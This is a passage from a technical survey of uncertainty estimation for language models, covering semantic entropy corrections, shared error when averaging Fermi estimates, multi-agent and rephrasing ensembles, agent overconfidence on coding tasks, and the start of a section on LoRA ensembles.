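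McCabe and Huang (2026) propose a newer correction in *SENECA*. It estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings by finding a value *p* such that, if those meanings together had probability *p*, ten samples would be expected to miss about *p*. In simulations with 72 known distributions and ten samples from each, it had the lowest average error of the tested estimators whenever there were more meanings than samples.

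### Spending samples on the uncertain questions

Semantic entropy can also be estimated from fewer samples. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start with a prior belief about how many meanings the answers to a question are likely to have and how the probability is split among them. They update this belief with each sampled answer. They also use the model's probability for the answer's exact wording as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If one wording of "Paris" has a probability of 0.7, the meaning "Paris" must have at least 0.7. Even a single sample can therefore be informative, because a wording with a probability of 0.98 leaves at most 0.02 for all other meanings.

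The estimate is the average entropy under the updated belief, and the variance of that belief measures its uncertainty. The system keeps sampling until the variance is low enough, so harder questions get more samples and easy ones may need only one or two. On average, this matched the detection quality of standard semantic entropy with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten.

The Bayesian estimate has the greatest advantage over the discrete version when there are few samples. With two samples for every question, its AUROC averaged 0.749 across three models and four question sets, compared with 0.677 for the discrete version. With five samples, the averages were 0.781 and 0.765. The Bayesian method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and a few hundred example questions to set the prior.

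### Repeated errors and varied truths

Even with better estimates, semantic entropy, like the vote share, can't distinguish a consistently false answer from a consistently correct one. If a model gives the same answer in every sample, the entropy is zero whether or not the answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude misconceptions learned from training data from the errors their method is meant to detect.

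*Too Consistent to Detect* measured the size of this blind spot with four open models and two question sets. It separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, often worse than chance. It can do worse than chance because a model's right answers sometimes vary a little while the repeated errors, by definition, do not, so the errors can have lower entropy than the right answers. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better on the repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86, so the internal states contain some information about these errors that is missing from the answers. Comparing the answers with those of a different model may also help.

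Raising the temperature might make some of these errors vary, but *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection (2026)* notes that aggressive sampling takes more compute and adds instability. Reasoning may cause semantic entropy to miss a larger share of errors, since it makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often. On Althoubi's three mathematics sets, turning on Qwen3's reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the number without it, partly because the model made fewer mistakes.

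The method can also fail in the opposite way, giving high entropy when the model's answers are all correct. "Name a continent" has seven right answers, and a model that varies among them will look very uncertain. McCabe and colleagues built their set of 131 questions from cases like this, including a request for a piece by Beethoven, which has hundreds of right answers. Entropy can also be too high when the method separates answers that should be grouped together. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

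### Degrees of similarity in place of groups

Kernel language entropy handles the date problem by allowing answers to be partly alike. It links each pair of answers in a network, with a weight that depends on how many directions of entailment hold. The full date and the year would therefore be linked, but more weakly than two paraphrases. The method then turns the network into a matrix, scales its eigenvalues λ_i to sum to 1, and computes −Σ λ_i ln λ_i. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs? (2026)*, many disconnected clusters give several large eigenvalues and high entropy, while a fully connected network gives one dominant eigenvalue and low entropy. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* points out that the result equals ordinary semantic entropy if links exist only between members of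 the same group.

Semantic nearest neighbor entropy works directly from a similarity score s_ij for each pair of answers:

score = −(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

Answers with many close neighbours lower the score, and the constant τ controls how much closeness matters. Both methods require more choices than grouping does, such as the similarity measure or scale constant, and produce values that are harder to interpret.

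### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected wrong answers, using sentence-length answers from the same five models. Given the margins of error, any of three scores could be the best: kernel language entropy, the hybrid estimate of the number of meanings, or the fractional estimate that the hybrid uses. Entropy with the hybrid correction came fourth or fifth, and nearest neighbor entropy came sixth. Both versions of standard semantic entropy ranked somewhere between seventh and eleventh.

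The Good-Turing correction made the entropy estimate more accurate but did not clearly improve its rank among error detectors, so a more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily detect errors better. The entropy of exact wordings came third or fourth, ahead of standard semantic entropy, which is the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues found. In McCabe and Huang's tests, a variant of their newer estimator had the third-highest overall AUROC.

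Semantic entropy also did poorly in Li, Fang and colleagues' *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets with five samples per question. These are the AUROCs for question answering:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT (do other samples contradict the answer?) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
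| Perplexity (from the answer's token probabilities) | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA (classifier trained on internal states) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy computed from five answers on all four models. SAPLMA did even better, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals.

The format of the answers probably explains part of the gap between these results and the earlier ones. Li and colleagues asked for worked solutions to math word problems and found an AUROC of only 0.52 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over two problem sets. On one of those sets, Ciosek and colleagues measured 0.86 with the same model and number of samples. They followed the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, which asks for a single brief sentence. Two worked solutions can reach the same answer by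 different steps without entailing each other, so the method may treat them as different meanings. If a program can extract the final answer from each solution, using vote share instead avoids this problem.

Wang and Zhang compared 24 scores that need only a model's text output, across four models and four dataset settings. No score was best in every setting, but methods that combined several signals did well in most. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of by entailment. Classifiers trained on the models' internals outperformed both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, including in the languages with less training text.

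The models in the studies by McCabe, Li, Datta and their co-authors had at most 70 billion parameters, so the rankings may not hold for the most capable current systems. P(True), a competing method, may compare better as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues observed that it seemed to get better with model size. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, it was worse than chance on all four question sets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but reached 0.65 to 0.84 with a newer 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

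## Fermi estimates with independent noise and shared error

Numerical answers have an advantage over votes because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the answers are averaged. This works to some extent even with repeated guesses from one person. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people the same eight general-knowledge questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart.

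In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much language models gain from the same method. They used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody can look up, such as how long a line everyone in Australia would form by joining hands.

### The questions and the teams

The main set had 529 questions, with true values from 10^−29 to 10^90. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered them in teams of 2 to 30. In the first round, all members of a team used the same model and prompt and did not see each other's answers, so a team of 30 gave 30 repeated samples. Over all team sizes and up to three passes through the questions, the models gave 2.51 million answers, usually about 350 per model for each question.

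The error of an estimate is its distance from the truth in orders of magnitude:

e = log10(estimate / true value)

An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. The team's answer is the geometric mean of its members' estimates, so the team's error is the arithmetic mean of the members' errors. Some estimates were wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude, so Fortuna and Bertalanič capped errors at 5 in either direction when averaging.

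The questions were hard for the models. Depending on the model, a single sample was within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) of the true answer in 12% to 34% of cases, and off by more than a factor of 100 in 30% to 63%.

### Why the error stops falling

The error of sample k on question j has three parts:

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the extra error that it makes on question j in every sample, and u_jk is the remainder, which varies from sample to sample and averages zero on each question. The sum μ + c_j is fixed once the model, prompt and question are fixed. The average error of n samples is:

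μ + c_j + (u_j1 + … + u_jn) / n

The fixed part is unchanged, because the average of n copies of a number is that number. The random part shrinks. If the samples are independent and each remainder has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. If A is the variance of c_j over the questions and B is the average variance of the remainders, then:

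expected squared error = μ² + A + B/n

More samples reduce only the last term. Taking the median doesn't reduce the others, because shifting every estimate by the same amount shifts the median by that amount.

For gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the fifteen models, one experiment gave A = 4.98 and B = 1.04. The table uses these values and leaves out μ².

| Samples averaged | A + B/n | Typical error (square root) | Typical error if A were zero |
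|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.02 | 2.45 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 2.28 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5.08 | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 5.01 | 2.24 | 0.19 |
| unlimited | 4.98 | 2.23 | 0 |

Going from one sample to five reduces the typical error by 0.17 orders of magnitude, and going from five to thirty reduces it by only another 0.04. Most of the other models had even less to gain from extra samples. In the median model, A made up 90.6% of the total variance A + B, so thirty samples were equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1 independent estimates.

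The measured gains were as small as this suggests. For the median model, a team of thirty had an average error 1.7% smaller than a single sample's, and for the model that gained most, 5.4% smaller. An earlier paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), tested the formula on ten of the models and found that it predicted the squared error of teams of every size to within 0.6% on average.

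### Where independence holds and where it fails

The small gain could have had another cause, namely that the members of a team weren't independent even on a single question. The correlations rule this out:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Remainders u of two samples from one model, on the same question | −0.010 to +0.032, depending on the model |
| Errors of two samples from one model, across questions | 0.906 |
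| Errors of single samples from two different models, across questions | 0.591 |
| Mean errors per question of two different models | 0.827 (0.64 to 0.67 by robust measures) |

The first row is what independent random draws should give. In a second check, Fortuna and Bertalanič built artificial teams by drawing at random from all of a model's answers to a question. Real teams of thirty had almost the same error as the artificial ones, with a median difference of 0.005 orders of magnitude. When they also gave each drawn error a random sign, which removes the fixed part of the error, teams of thirty cut the error by 74% to 79%. The random draws were therefore effectively independent, and the fixed part accounted for nearly all of the missing benefit.

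The near-zero correlations depend on comparing answers from the same pass through the questions. Some passes used a revised prompt, which shifted all of a team's answers together. When Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this and measured remainders from the model's overall mean for each question, the correlation rose to as much as 0.65 for one model. Revising the prompt can therefore change the "fixed" part, while drawing more samples with the same prompt can't.

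The last row of the table shows that the fixed errors of different models are also correlated. Two models tend to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, even though they answered separately. The correlation is higher for mean errors than for single samples because averaging reduces each model's random noise but not the error they share.

### Pooling the biases of fifteen models

If the models' overall biases (μ) were independent, with some positive and some negative, averaging 15 models would shrink the typical bias by a factor of about √15 (3.87). The actual factor was 1.00, or no reduction, because all fifteen models overestimated on average. For five of them, though, the bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Biases of +0.6 and −0.4 average to +0.1, but biases of +0.6 and +0.4 average to +0.5, which is no smaller than the typical bias of the two.

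The direction of the error also depended on the size of the quantity. Each of the fifteen models, on average, overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion, so no weighted average of the models could be unbiased in either range.

Pooling did help with the question-specific errors (c_j), because these were not perfectly correlated. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of the five-member teams built from each model alone. But it did not clearly beat the best of those teams, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of only gpt-oss-20b.

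### Other explanations for the correlation

Two models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share mistaken beliefs. If two models had no relevant information and answered "one million" to every question, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because only the true value would vary. The models' tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones correlates their errors in the same way, but less strongly. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the linear relation between error and true value, the correlation by robust measures was still 0.60 to 0.69. That linear relation accounted for only 17% of A in the median model.

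Extreme questions inflate the correlation of 0.827, because a few enormous or tiny answers can dominate an ordinary correlation. A better summary is the range of 0.64 to 0.67 that Fortuna and Bertalanič got when they used ranks, capped the errors, or dropped the 43 questions with true values above 10^15 or below 10^−15.

Errors in the answer key would also make all models look wrong together. The audit flagged 29 questions on which the models broadly agreed but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. Four of these could be checked elsewhere, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 questions lowered the average size of the models' joint error by only 5.3%.

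The earlier paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič used a much broader filter and got a less reassuring result. It dropped 144 questions on which the median model estimate was more than three orders of magnitude from the answer key, including one whose key gives a person about 10^90 ancestors. The correlation between models then fell from 0.63 to 0.41. This filter probably overcorrects, since it also removes questions with a correct key on which the models shared a large error. The true correlation may well lie between the two figures. The fixed part still made up 82% of the squared error on the remaining questions, compared with 87% before, so the limit on how much averaging one model's samples can reduce error hardly depends on the key.

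Model family explains very little of the correlation. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of 0.833 and pairs from different families 0.825, a difference well within chance. The rest comes from some mix of similar training text and features of the questions that mislead every model, which the study can't separate.

Some of the fixed error may come from the prompt format, which required the answer before the reasoning. These models were also all fairly small, but larger models can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

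### When averaging does more

The balance between independent noise and shared error varies with the task. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models 15 questions about how many marbles, coins or sweets fit into containers such as a shot glass. They measured error as a fraction of the true count. For Llama 2 70B, the median of thirty samples had an average error of 0.49, compared with 29.16 for the single answer at temperature 0. For GPT-4, the figures were 1.00 and 1.04. Llama's samples included wild guesses that a median discards, whereas GPT-4 mostly repeated the same errors.

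Fortuna and Bertalanič reused these 15 questions. The fixed part was only 19% of gpt-oss-20b's error variance on them, compared with 84% on the main set, and averaging thirty samples cut the model's error by 21.7% instead of 5.4%. With so few questions these figures are rough, but they fit the formula.

People show a similar pattern. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) asked people to estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. After a dozen practice trials with feedback, participants were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging one person's guesses then no longer helped, but averaging guesses from different people still helped.

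### What a narrow spread measures

On the Australian question, the spread of the samples understated the error. Five samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave 2.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 25 million metres. Their geometric mean is about 4.5 million, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 15 million. The answer key gives 46 million. In four of the five samples, the final figure was roughly a tenth of the product in the written reasoning. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew this example at random from 115 questions on which the five samples lay within a factor of ten of one another but their mean was wrong by more than a factor of ten.

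The interval is a reasonable estimate of where the average of many more samples would fall, so it measures the model's repeatability. It doesn't reflect the fixed part of the error, because multiplying every estimate by a hundred would leave the spread in orders of magnitude unchanged. The spread also depends on the sampling settings. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models, the typical spread within a team grew from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%.

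A narrow spread could still be a useful sign if models repeated themselves more on the questions they know best. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* Each model predicted chemical properties of molecules three times and stated an uncertainty with every prediction. On three datasets with no sign of memorisation, the stated uncertainty had a rank correlation of mostly 0.2 to 0.4 with the size of the error, and the spread of the three predictions was a better guide to the error in only 8 of 126 comparisons. On a fourth dataset, which most of the models had partly memorised, the spread was better in 24 of 42. A model that remembers a published value tends to repeat it, so a narrow spread on that dataset is often a sign of a correct answer. Three predictions give only a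 crude estimate of the spread, so it might have done better with more predictions.

Asking for an interval doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for 99% confidence intervals on Fermi questions and found that these contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it about equally often whether the prompt asked for 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) likewise found only a weak relation between confidence and accuracy in six frontier models.

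Information about the fixed part has to come from outside the samples, for instance from questions with known answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from a model's mean estimates to the true values and tested it on other questions. This removed the overall bias μ but left A essentially unchanged, because the line can't correct errors that vary from question to question.

Epstein and colleagues instead used conformal prediction, which corrects the intervals using questions with known answers. For each of these labelled questions, they measured how far the truth lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it lay inside. They then widened every new interval at both ends by a distance large enough to have covered the required share of the labelled questions. With 500 labelled questions and a 99% target, that is the 496th smallest distance. The corrected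 intervals contained the truth about 99% of the time. The method guarantees this coverage on average over questions similar to the labelled ones, not for each question. It also widens every interval by the same amount, including those that were already wide enough.

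## Agents that see the question differently

If every sample answers the same prompt, more samples can't correct an error that the prompt causes. Giving each agent a different version of the question, a different role or different information can address this without a second model. The agents still share one set of weights, so this can only help when the model has the relevant knowledge and some prompts fail to bring it out. These ensembles also tend to use more computation than repeated sampling from one prompt, so a fair test has to give both methods the same amount of computation, which few studies have done.

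### Rewording the question

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had three small open models reword multiple-choice questions and answer ten versions of each, always picking the most probable token. The confidence in an answer was its share of the votes across the versions. When Mistral-7B replaced words with synonyms in a set of school science questions, the ECE was 0.12 and the AUROC 0.85. The baseline, a single answer with confidence fixed at 100%, had an ECE of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.5.

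But accuracy fell from 74% to 62%, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. They also read the model's probabilities for the options from one run on the original question, and these had a better Brier score than the rewordings in seven of nine combinations of model and question set.

*SPUQ* (2024) proposes a similar method for free-text answers. It argues that repeated samples mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty, and that changing the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty. There is reason to doubt an answer that changes with the wording, but a model can also give the same false answer to every version of a question.

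Wang and Zhang compared rewording with plain sampling, using nearly equal amounts of computation. Models either answered a question and four rewordings of it, or answered the original question five times. The SPUQ score, which measures how similar the answers are using numerical representations of their text, had an average AUROC of 0.776 with rewording. A comparable similarity score for the five plain samples averaged 0.765. Rewording scored higher for all four models on both sets of factual questions, but lower for all four on a set of conversational questions. Checking whether the plain samples contradicted the model's main answer worked slightly better than either similarity score, with an AUROC of 0.783. How the answers were compared therefore mattered about as much as whether the question was reworded.

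### New questions that need the same fact

In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) changed more than the wording of questions. They noticed that a model can be confidently wrong on one question and right on another that depends on the same fact. When they asked which film was Brad Pitt's first as the main protagonist, Llama 3 70B wrongly answered *Thelma & Louise*. When they asked how the film with his first leading role had influenced Gothic horror, the model correctly named *The Dark Side of the Sun* and replied that it wasn't Gothic horror. Extra context can also mislead a model. Claude 3 Sonnet named the white peony as Shanghai's city flower, instead of the magnolia, when the question mentioned the Yangtze River Delta, where the white peony is native.

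Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, has five steps:

1. The model writes new questions that require the original fact but don't reveal it. The final set has the original question, a paraphrase and three questions from different angles. For "What type of cancer kills the most women in the U.S.?", one of these asks for the most common symptom of the deadliest cancer for women.
2. Five agents, all running on the same model, answer one question each. The model extracts the answer to the original question from each reply.
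3. Each agent sees the question and answer of one agent that disagrees with it, then keeps or changes its own answer. This repeats until all the agents agree, none has changed its answer for two rounds, or the rounds reach a limit. These one-on-one exchanges are more restricted than the open debates covered later.
4. Agents that changed their answers often get less weight.
5. The weights of the agents behind each final answer are added up, and the entropy of these totals is the uncertainty score.

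If there were R rounds and agent j changed its answer in r_j of them, its weight is:

w_j = (R − r_j + 1) / Σ_k (R − r_k + 1)

Suppose that, over three rounds, three agents never changed their answers, one changed once and one changed every round. Their weights are 4/16, 4/16, 4/16, 3/16 and 1/16. If only the agent that changed every round disagrees at the end, the answers have weights of 15/16 and 1/16, and the entropy is 0.23 nats. If only one of the agents that never changed disagrees, the weights are 12/16 and 4/16, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. An unweighted four-to-one vote would give 0.50 nats in both cases.

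Feng and colleagues tested the method on 3,280 questions from four sources. PopQA asks about well-known and obscure people, places and works, FreshQA about facts that change slowly or never, TruthfulQA about topics with common misconceptions, and FalseQA asks questions with false premises. These are the AUROCs, with semantic entropy computed from five samples of the original question:

| Question set | Claude 3 Sonnet, semantic entropy | Claude 3 Sonnet, agents | Llama 3 70B, semantic entropy | Llama 3 70B, agents |
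|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, well-known | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| PopQA, obscure | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| FreshQA | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.632 | 0.697 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| FalseQA | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| All questions | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

The agents also did better overall than P(True), kernel language entropy and three other measures of similarity between samples, though P(True) did better on FalseQA with Llama, with an AUROC of 0.698. Feng and colleagues call their score better calibrated, but their evidence is AUROC, which measures only ranking.

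### Twenty-five calls against five

DiverseAgentEntropy makes an average of 25 model calls per question, compared with six for semantic entropy. Feng and colleagues didn't test the baselines with 25 calls, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. Five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, so another 20 might close part of the gap to the agents, which is 0.04 for Claude and 0.02 for Llama. More samples wouldn't help when a question's wording misleads the model every time.

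Two partial versions of the method give some evidence that the differences between agents matter. In one, the agents answered different questions but didn't exchange answers. In the other, they exchanged answers but all started from the original question. Both did worse than the full method, though they also needed fewer calls.

A more direct comparison is accuracy on the questions the system answers after abstaining on uncertain ones. For Llama, a vote among five paraphrases and the full method both abstained on 8.4% of the questions. On the rest, the vote, which took seven calls, was 81.8% accurate, and the full method was 84.1% accurate.

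For Claude, varying the questions without an exchange created too much disagreement. The system abstained on 34% of the questions and answered 56% of all questions correctly, compared with 72% for a vote among five plain samples. Much of this disagreement must have been on questions that Claude could answer. With the exchange, the system abstained on 22% and answered 69% correctly.

The exchange can also spread an error. In a trial with 50 false-premise questions that the models could not answer, the agents settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and still disagreed in 36%. In the other 10%, they agreed on a wrong answer, which made the entropy zero. Feng and colleagues prove that the agents' weighted answers converge to the model's underlying belief, but the proof assumes that the model knows the answer and that most exchanges move the agents towards it.

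Comparisons elsewhere that hold computation equal give some reason to suspect that extra computation explains part of such gains. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested two methods in which a model criticises and then revises its work, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both did worse than repeated sampling when given the same number of tokens. The paper also notes that comparisons at equal computation appear mostly in papers proposing a new method.

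### Different roles for the same question

Designers can also leave the question unchanged and give the agents different roles. Wang and Zhang tested one such system, Collab, in which five agents with assigned skills propose answers and five general agents discuss them. Collab's confidence is the average of the confidences stated by the general agents that support the winning answer. The table compares Collab with other ways of getting a stated confidence, with results averaged over four models and three sets of free-text questions.

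| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Collab, ten agents | 0.787 | 0.161 |
| One response that lists several answers with probabilities | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Five samples, each with one answer and a confidence | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Five samples, each listing several answers with probabilities | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| SteerConf, prompts asking for different levels of caution | 0.826 | 0.162 |

Collab used at least twice as many calls as the five-sample methods and did worse on both measures. Wang and Zhang suggest that agents with minority answers switched too easily to the majority answer, which can strengthen a wrong consensus. SteerConf ranked answers much better than Collab did. It assigns higher confidence when answers and confidence levels stay stable as the prompt moves from cautious to confident. But its AUROC was almost the same as with five samples from one well-designed prompt, and its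 calibration was worse.

### Learning from the content of a disagreement

A three-to-two vote has the same vote share whether the minority has found a serious flaw or made a mistake. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) used the agents' reasoning as well as the vote count to try to tell these cases apart. Five agents ran on Qwen3.5-27B, each with a different instruction: reason analytically, play devil's advocate, focus on knowledge, answer intuitively or verify systematically. They answered 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions without seeing one another's answers.

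When the vote was split, the same model read all five responses and scored several features of the disagreement:

- how much evidence the majority and minority shared
- how much new information the minority added
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression then combined these features with the vote share:

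P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_0 + b_1x_1 + … + b_9x_9)))

Each x is a feature (the point of divergence is represented by three), and each b is a weight learned from questions with known answers. Jiang trained the regression on four fifths of each question set and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every question had been tested. A second version replaced the model's scores with distances between numerical representations of the agents' reasoning, such as the distance between the centres of the majority and minority groups.

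These are the averages over the four question sets, with the Brier scores averaged here from the separate results:

| Confidence score | Trained on correct answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | no | 0.770 | 0.084 | 0.12 |
| One further call that reads all responses and gives its own answer and confidence | no | 0.791 | 0.098 | 0.11 |
| Regression on distances | yes | 0.773 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
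| Regression on features scored by the model | yes | 0.802 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

The improvement in calibration probably came more from the labelled data than from the analysis of disagreement. The distances barely improved the ranking, from 0.770 to 0.773, yet the regression on them halved the ECE. Recalibrating the vote share alone on the same labels might have achieved much of this reduction, but Jiang did not try it.

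Labels alone can't explain why the regression on scored features had a higher AUROC, because recalibrating the vote shares without changing their order leaves their AUROC unchanged. The features seem to contain some information about which majorities are wrong. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the agents mostly got right, the regression's AUROC was 0.766, below the vote share's 0.796.

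The labels can come from a different kind of question. When Jiang trained the regression on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was again 0.802. Jiang reports only AUROC for this test, so it is unclear whether the calibration carries over. It might not if the new questions are much harder, because the learned weights reflect how often majorities were right in training.

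The extra computation was small, at one call for each of the 59% of questions where the agents disagreed. The single reader in the second row of the table needed a call for every question and ranked answers slightly worse on average. But Jiang didn't test five agents with identical prompts, so the results don't show whether the roles helped. The same analysis might work on ordinary repeated samples, which also disagree.

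The method is weak on unanimous votes because it gives them default feature values, which provide little basis for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the yes-or-no questions, its AUROC among unanimous answers was only 0.59.

### Estimates before and after the work

Agents can also differ in what they have seen. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that an attempt at a coding task would succeed, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent read the task and the existing code before the work began. Another reviewed the finished patch (the changes to the code). A third also saw the patch but was told to look for faults before giving an estimate. All three ran on the same model as the agent that did the work.

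The actual success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the estimates were far too high. GPT's reviewer, for example, estimated 73% on average. The table shows results for the single agents and for three ways to combine the estimates from before and after the work.

| Estimate | GPT ECE | GPT AUROC | Gemini ECE | Gemini AUROC | Claude ECE | Claude AUROC |
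|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Lower of the two | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Higher of the two | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| After the work, looking for faults | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

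Taking the lower of the two estimates cut the ECE of the review from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but barely helped for Gemini. In one case, the agent that hadn't seen the patch gave a 45% chance of success because the task needed a setting name that was hard to know without outside documentation. The reviewer found the patch plausible and gave 82%. The patch failed, so the lower estimate was closer.

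Most of this improvement came from lowering estimates that were too high. The AUROC hardly changed, so the lower estimate was no better at separating successes from failures. The lower of two varying estimates is, on average, below either one, so taking the lower estimate from two reviews with the same prompt would also have reduced the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues did not run that comparison.

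The fault-finding agent had a lower ECE than any of the combinations. On one task, a one-line patch that added a missing field to a list failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working, but the fault-finding agent noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%.

For GPT, however, looking for faults lowered the estimates by almost the same amount on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12). Recalibrating the ordinary review with a logistic curve brought its ECE down to 0.01, far below the fault-finder's 0.30. Claude's estimates fell by 0.08 on good patches and 0.16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 0.05 and 0.18. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these two models found real problems, but with only 100 tasks, neither model's difference between good and bad patches was statistically significant.

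Estimates made during the work could have a low ECE and still barely separate runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. Claude's ECE was 0.19 halfway through and GPT's was 0.19 at the three-quarter point, both lower than the fault-finder's. But confidence had fallen about equally in both kinds of run, and the AUROCs were only 0.52 and 0.53. Every method in the table had a worse Brier score than a constant guess of 50%.

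The fault-finder also used more computation, costing $0.52 per task compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. Two ordinary reviews would have cost slightly less than one search for faults. The study didn't test that option, so it can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the longer search.

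## Copies of one model with different weights

Agents that differ only in their prompts share every weight, along with whatever those weights get wrong. Training several copies of a network separately gives each copy its own weights. The classical version is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, build as follows:

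1. Give several networks (five by default) the same architecture but different random starting weights.
2. Train each network on the full dataset, shuffled into a different order.
3. Run every network on the new question and average their probabilities.

The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, to add variety, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from.

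A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. A true deep ensemble would repeat that phase for every member. Fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training) full copies of one pretrained model takes less compute, but each copy needs as much storage as the original. LLaMA-13b, an open model, takes up 25 GB on disk (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023, *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*), so five copies would need 125 GB.

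### Low-rank adapters

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a pretrained matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices and a constant α. For member m:

W_m = W + α B_m A_m

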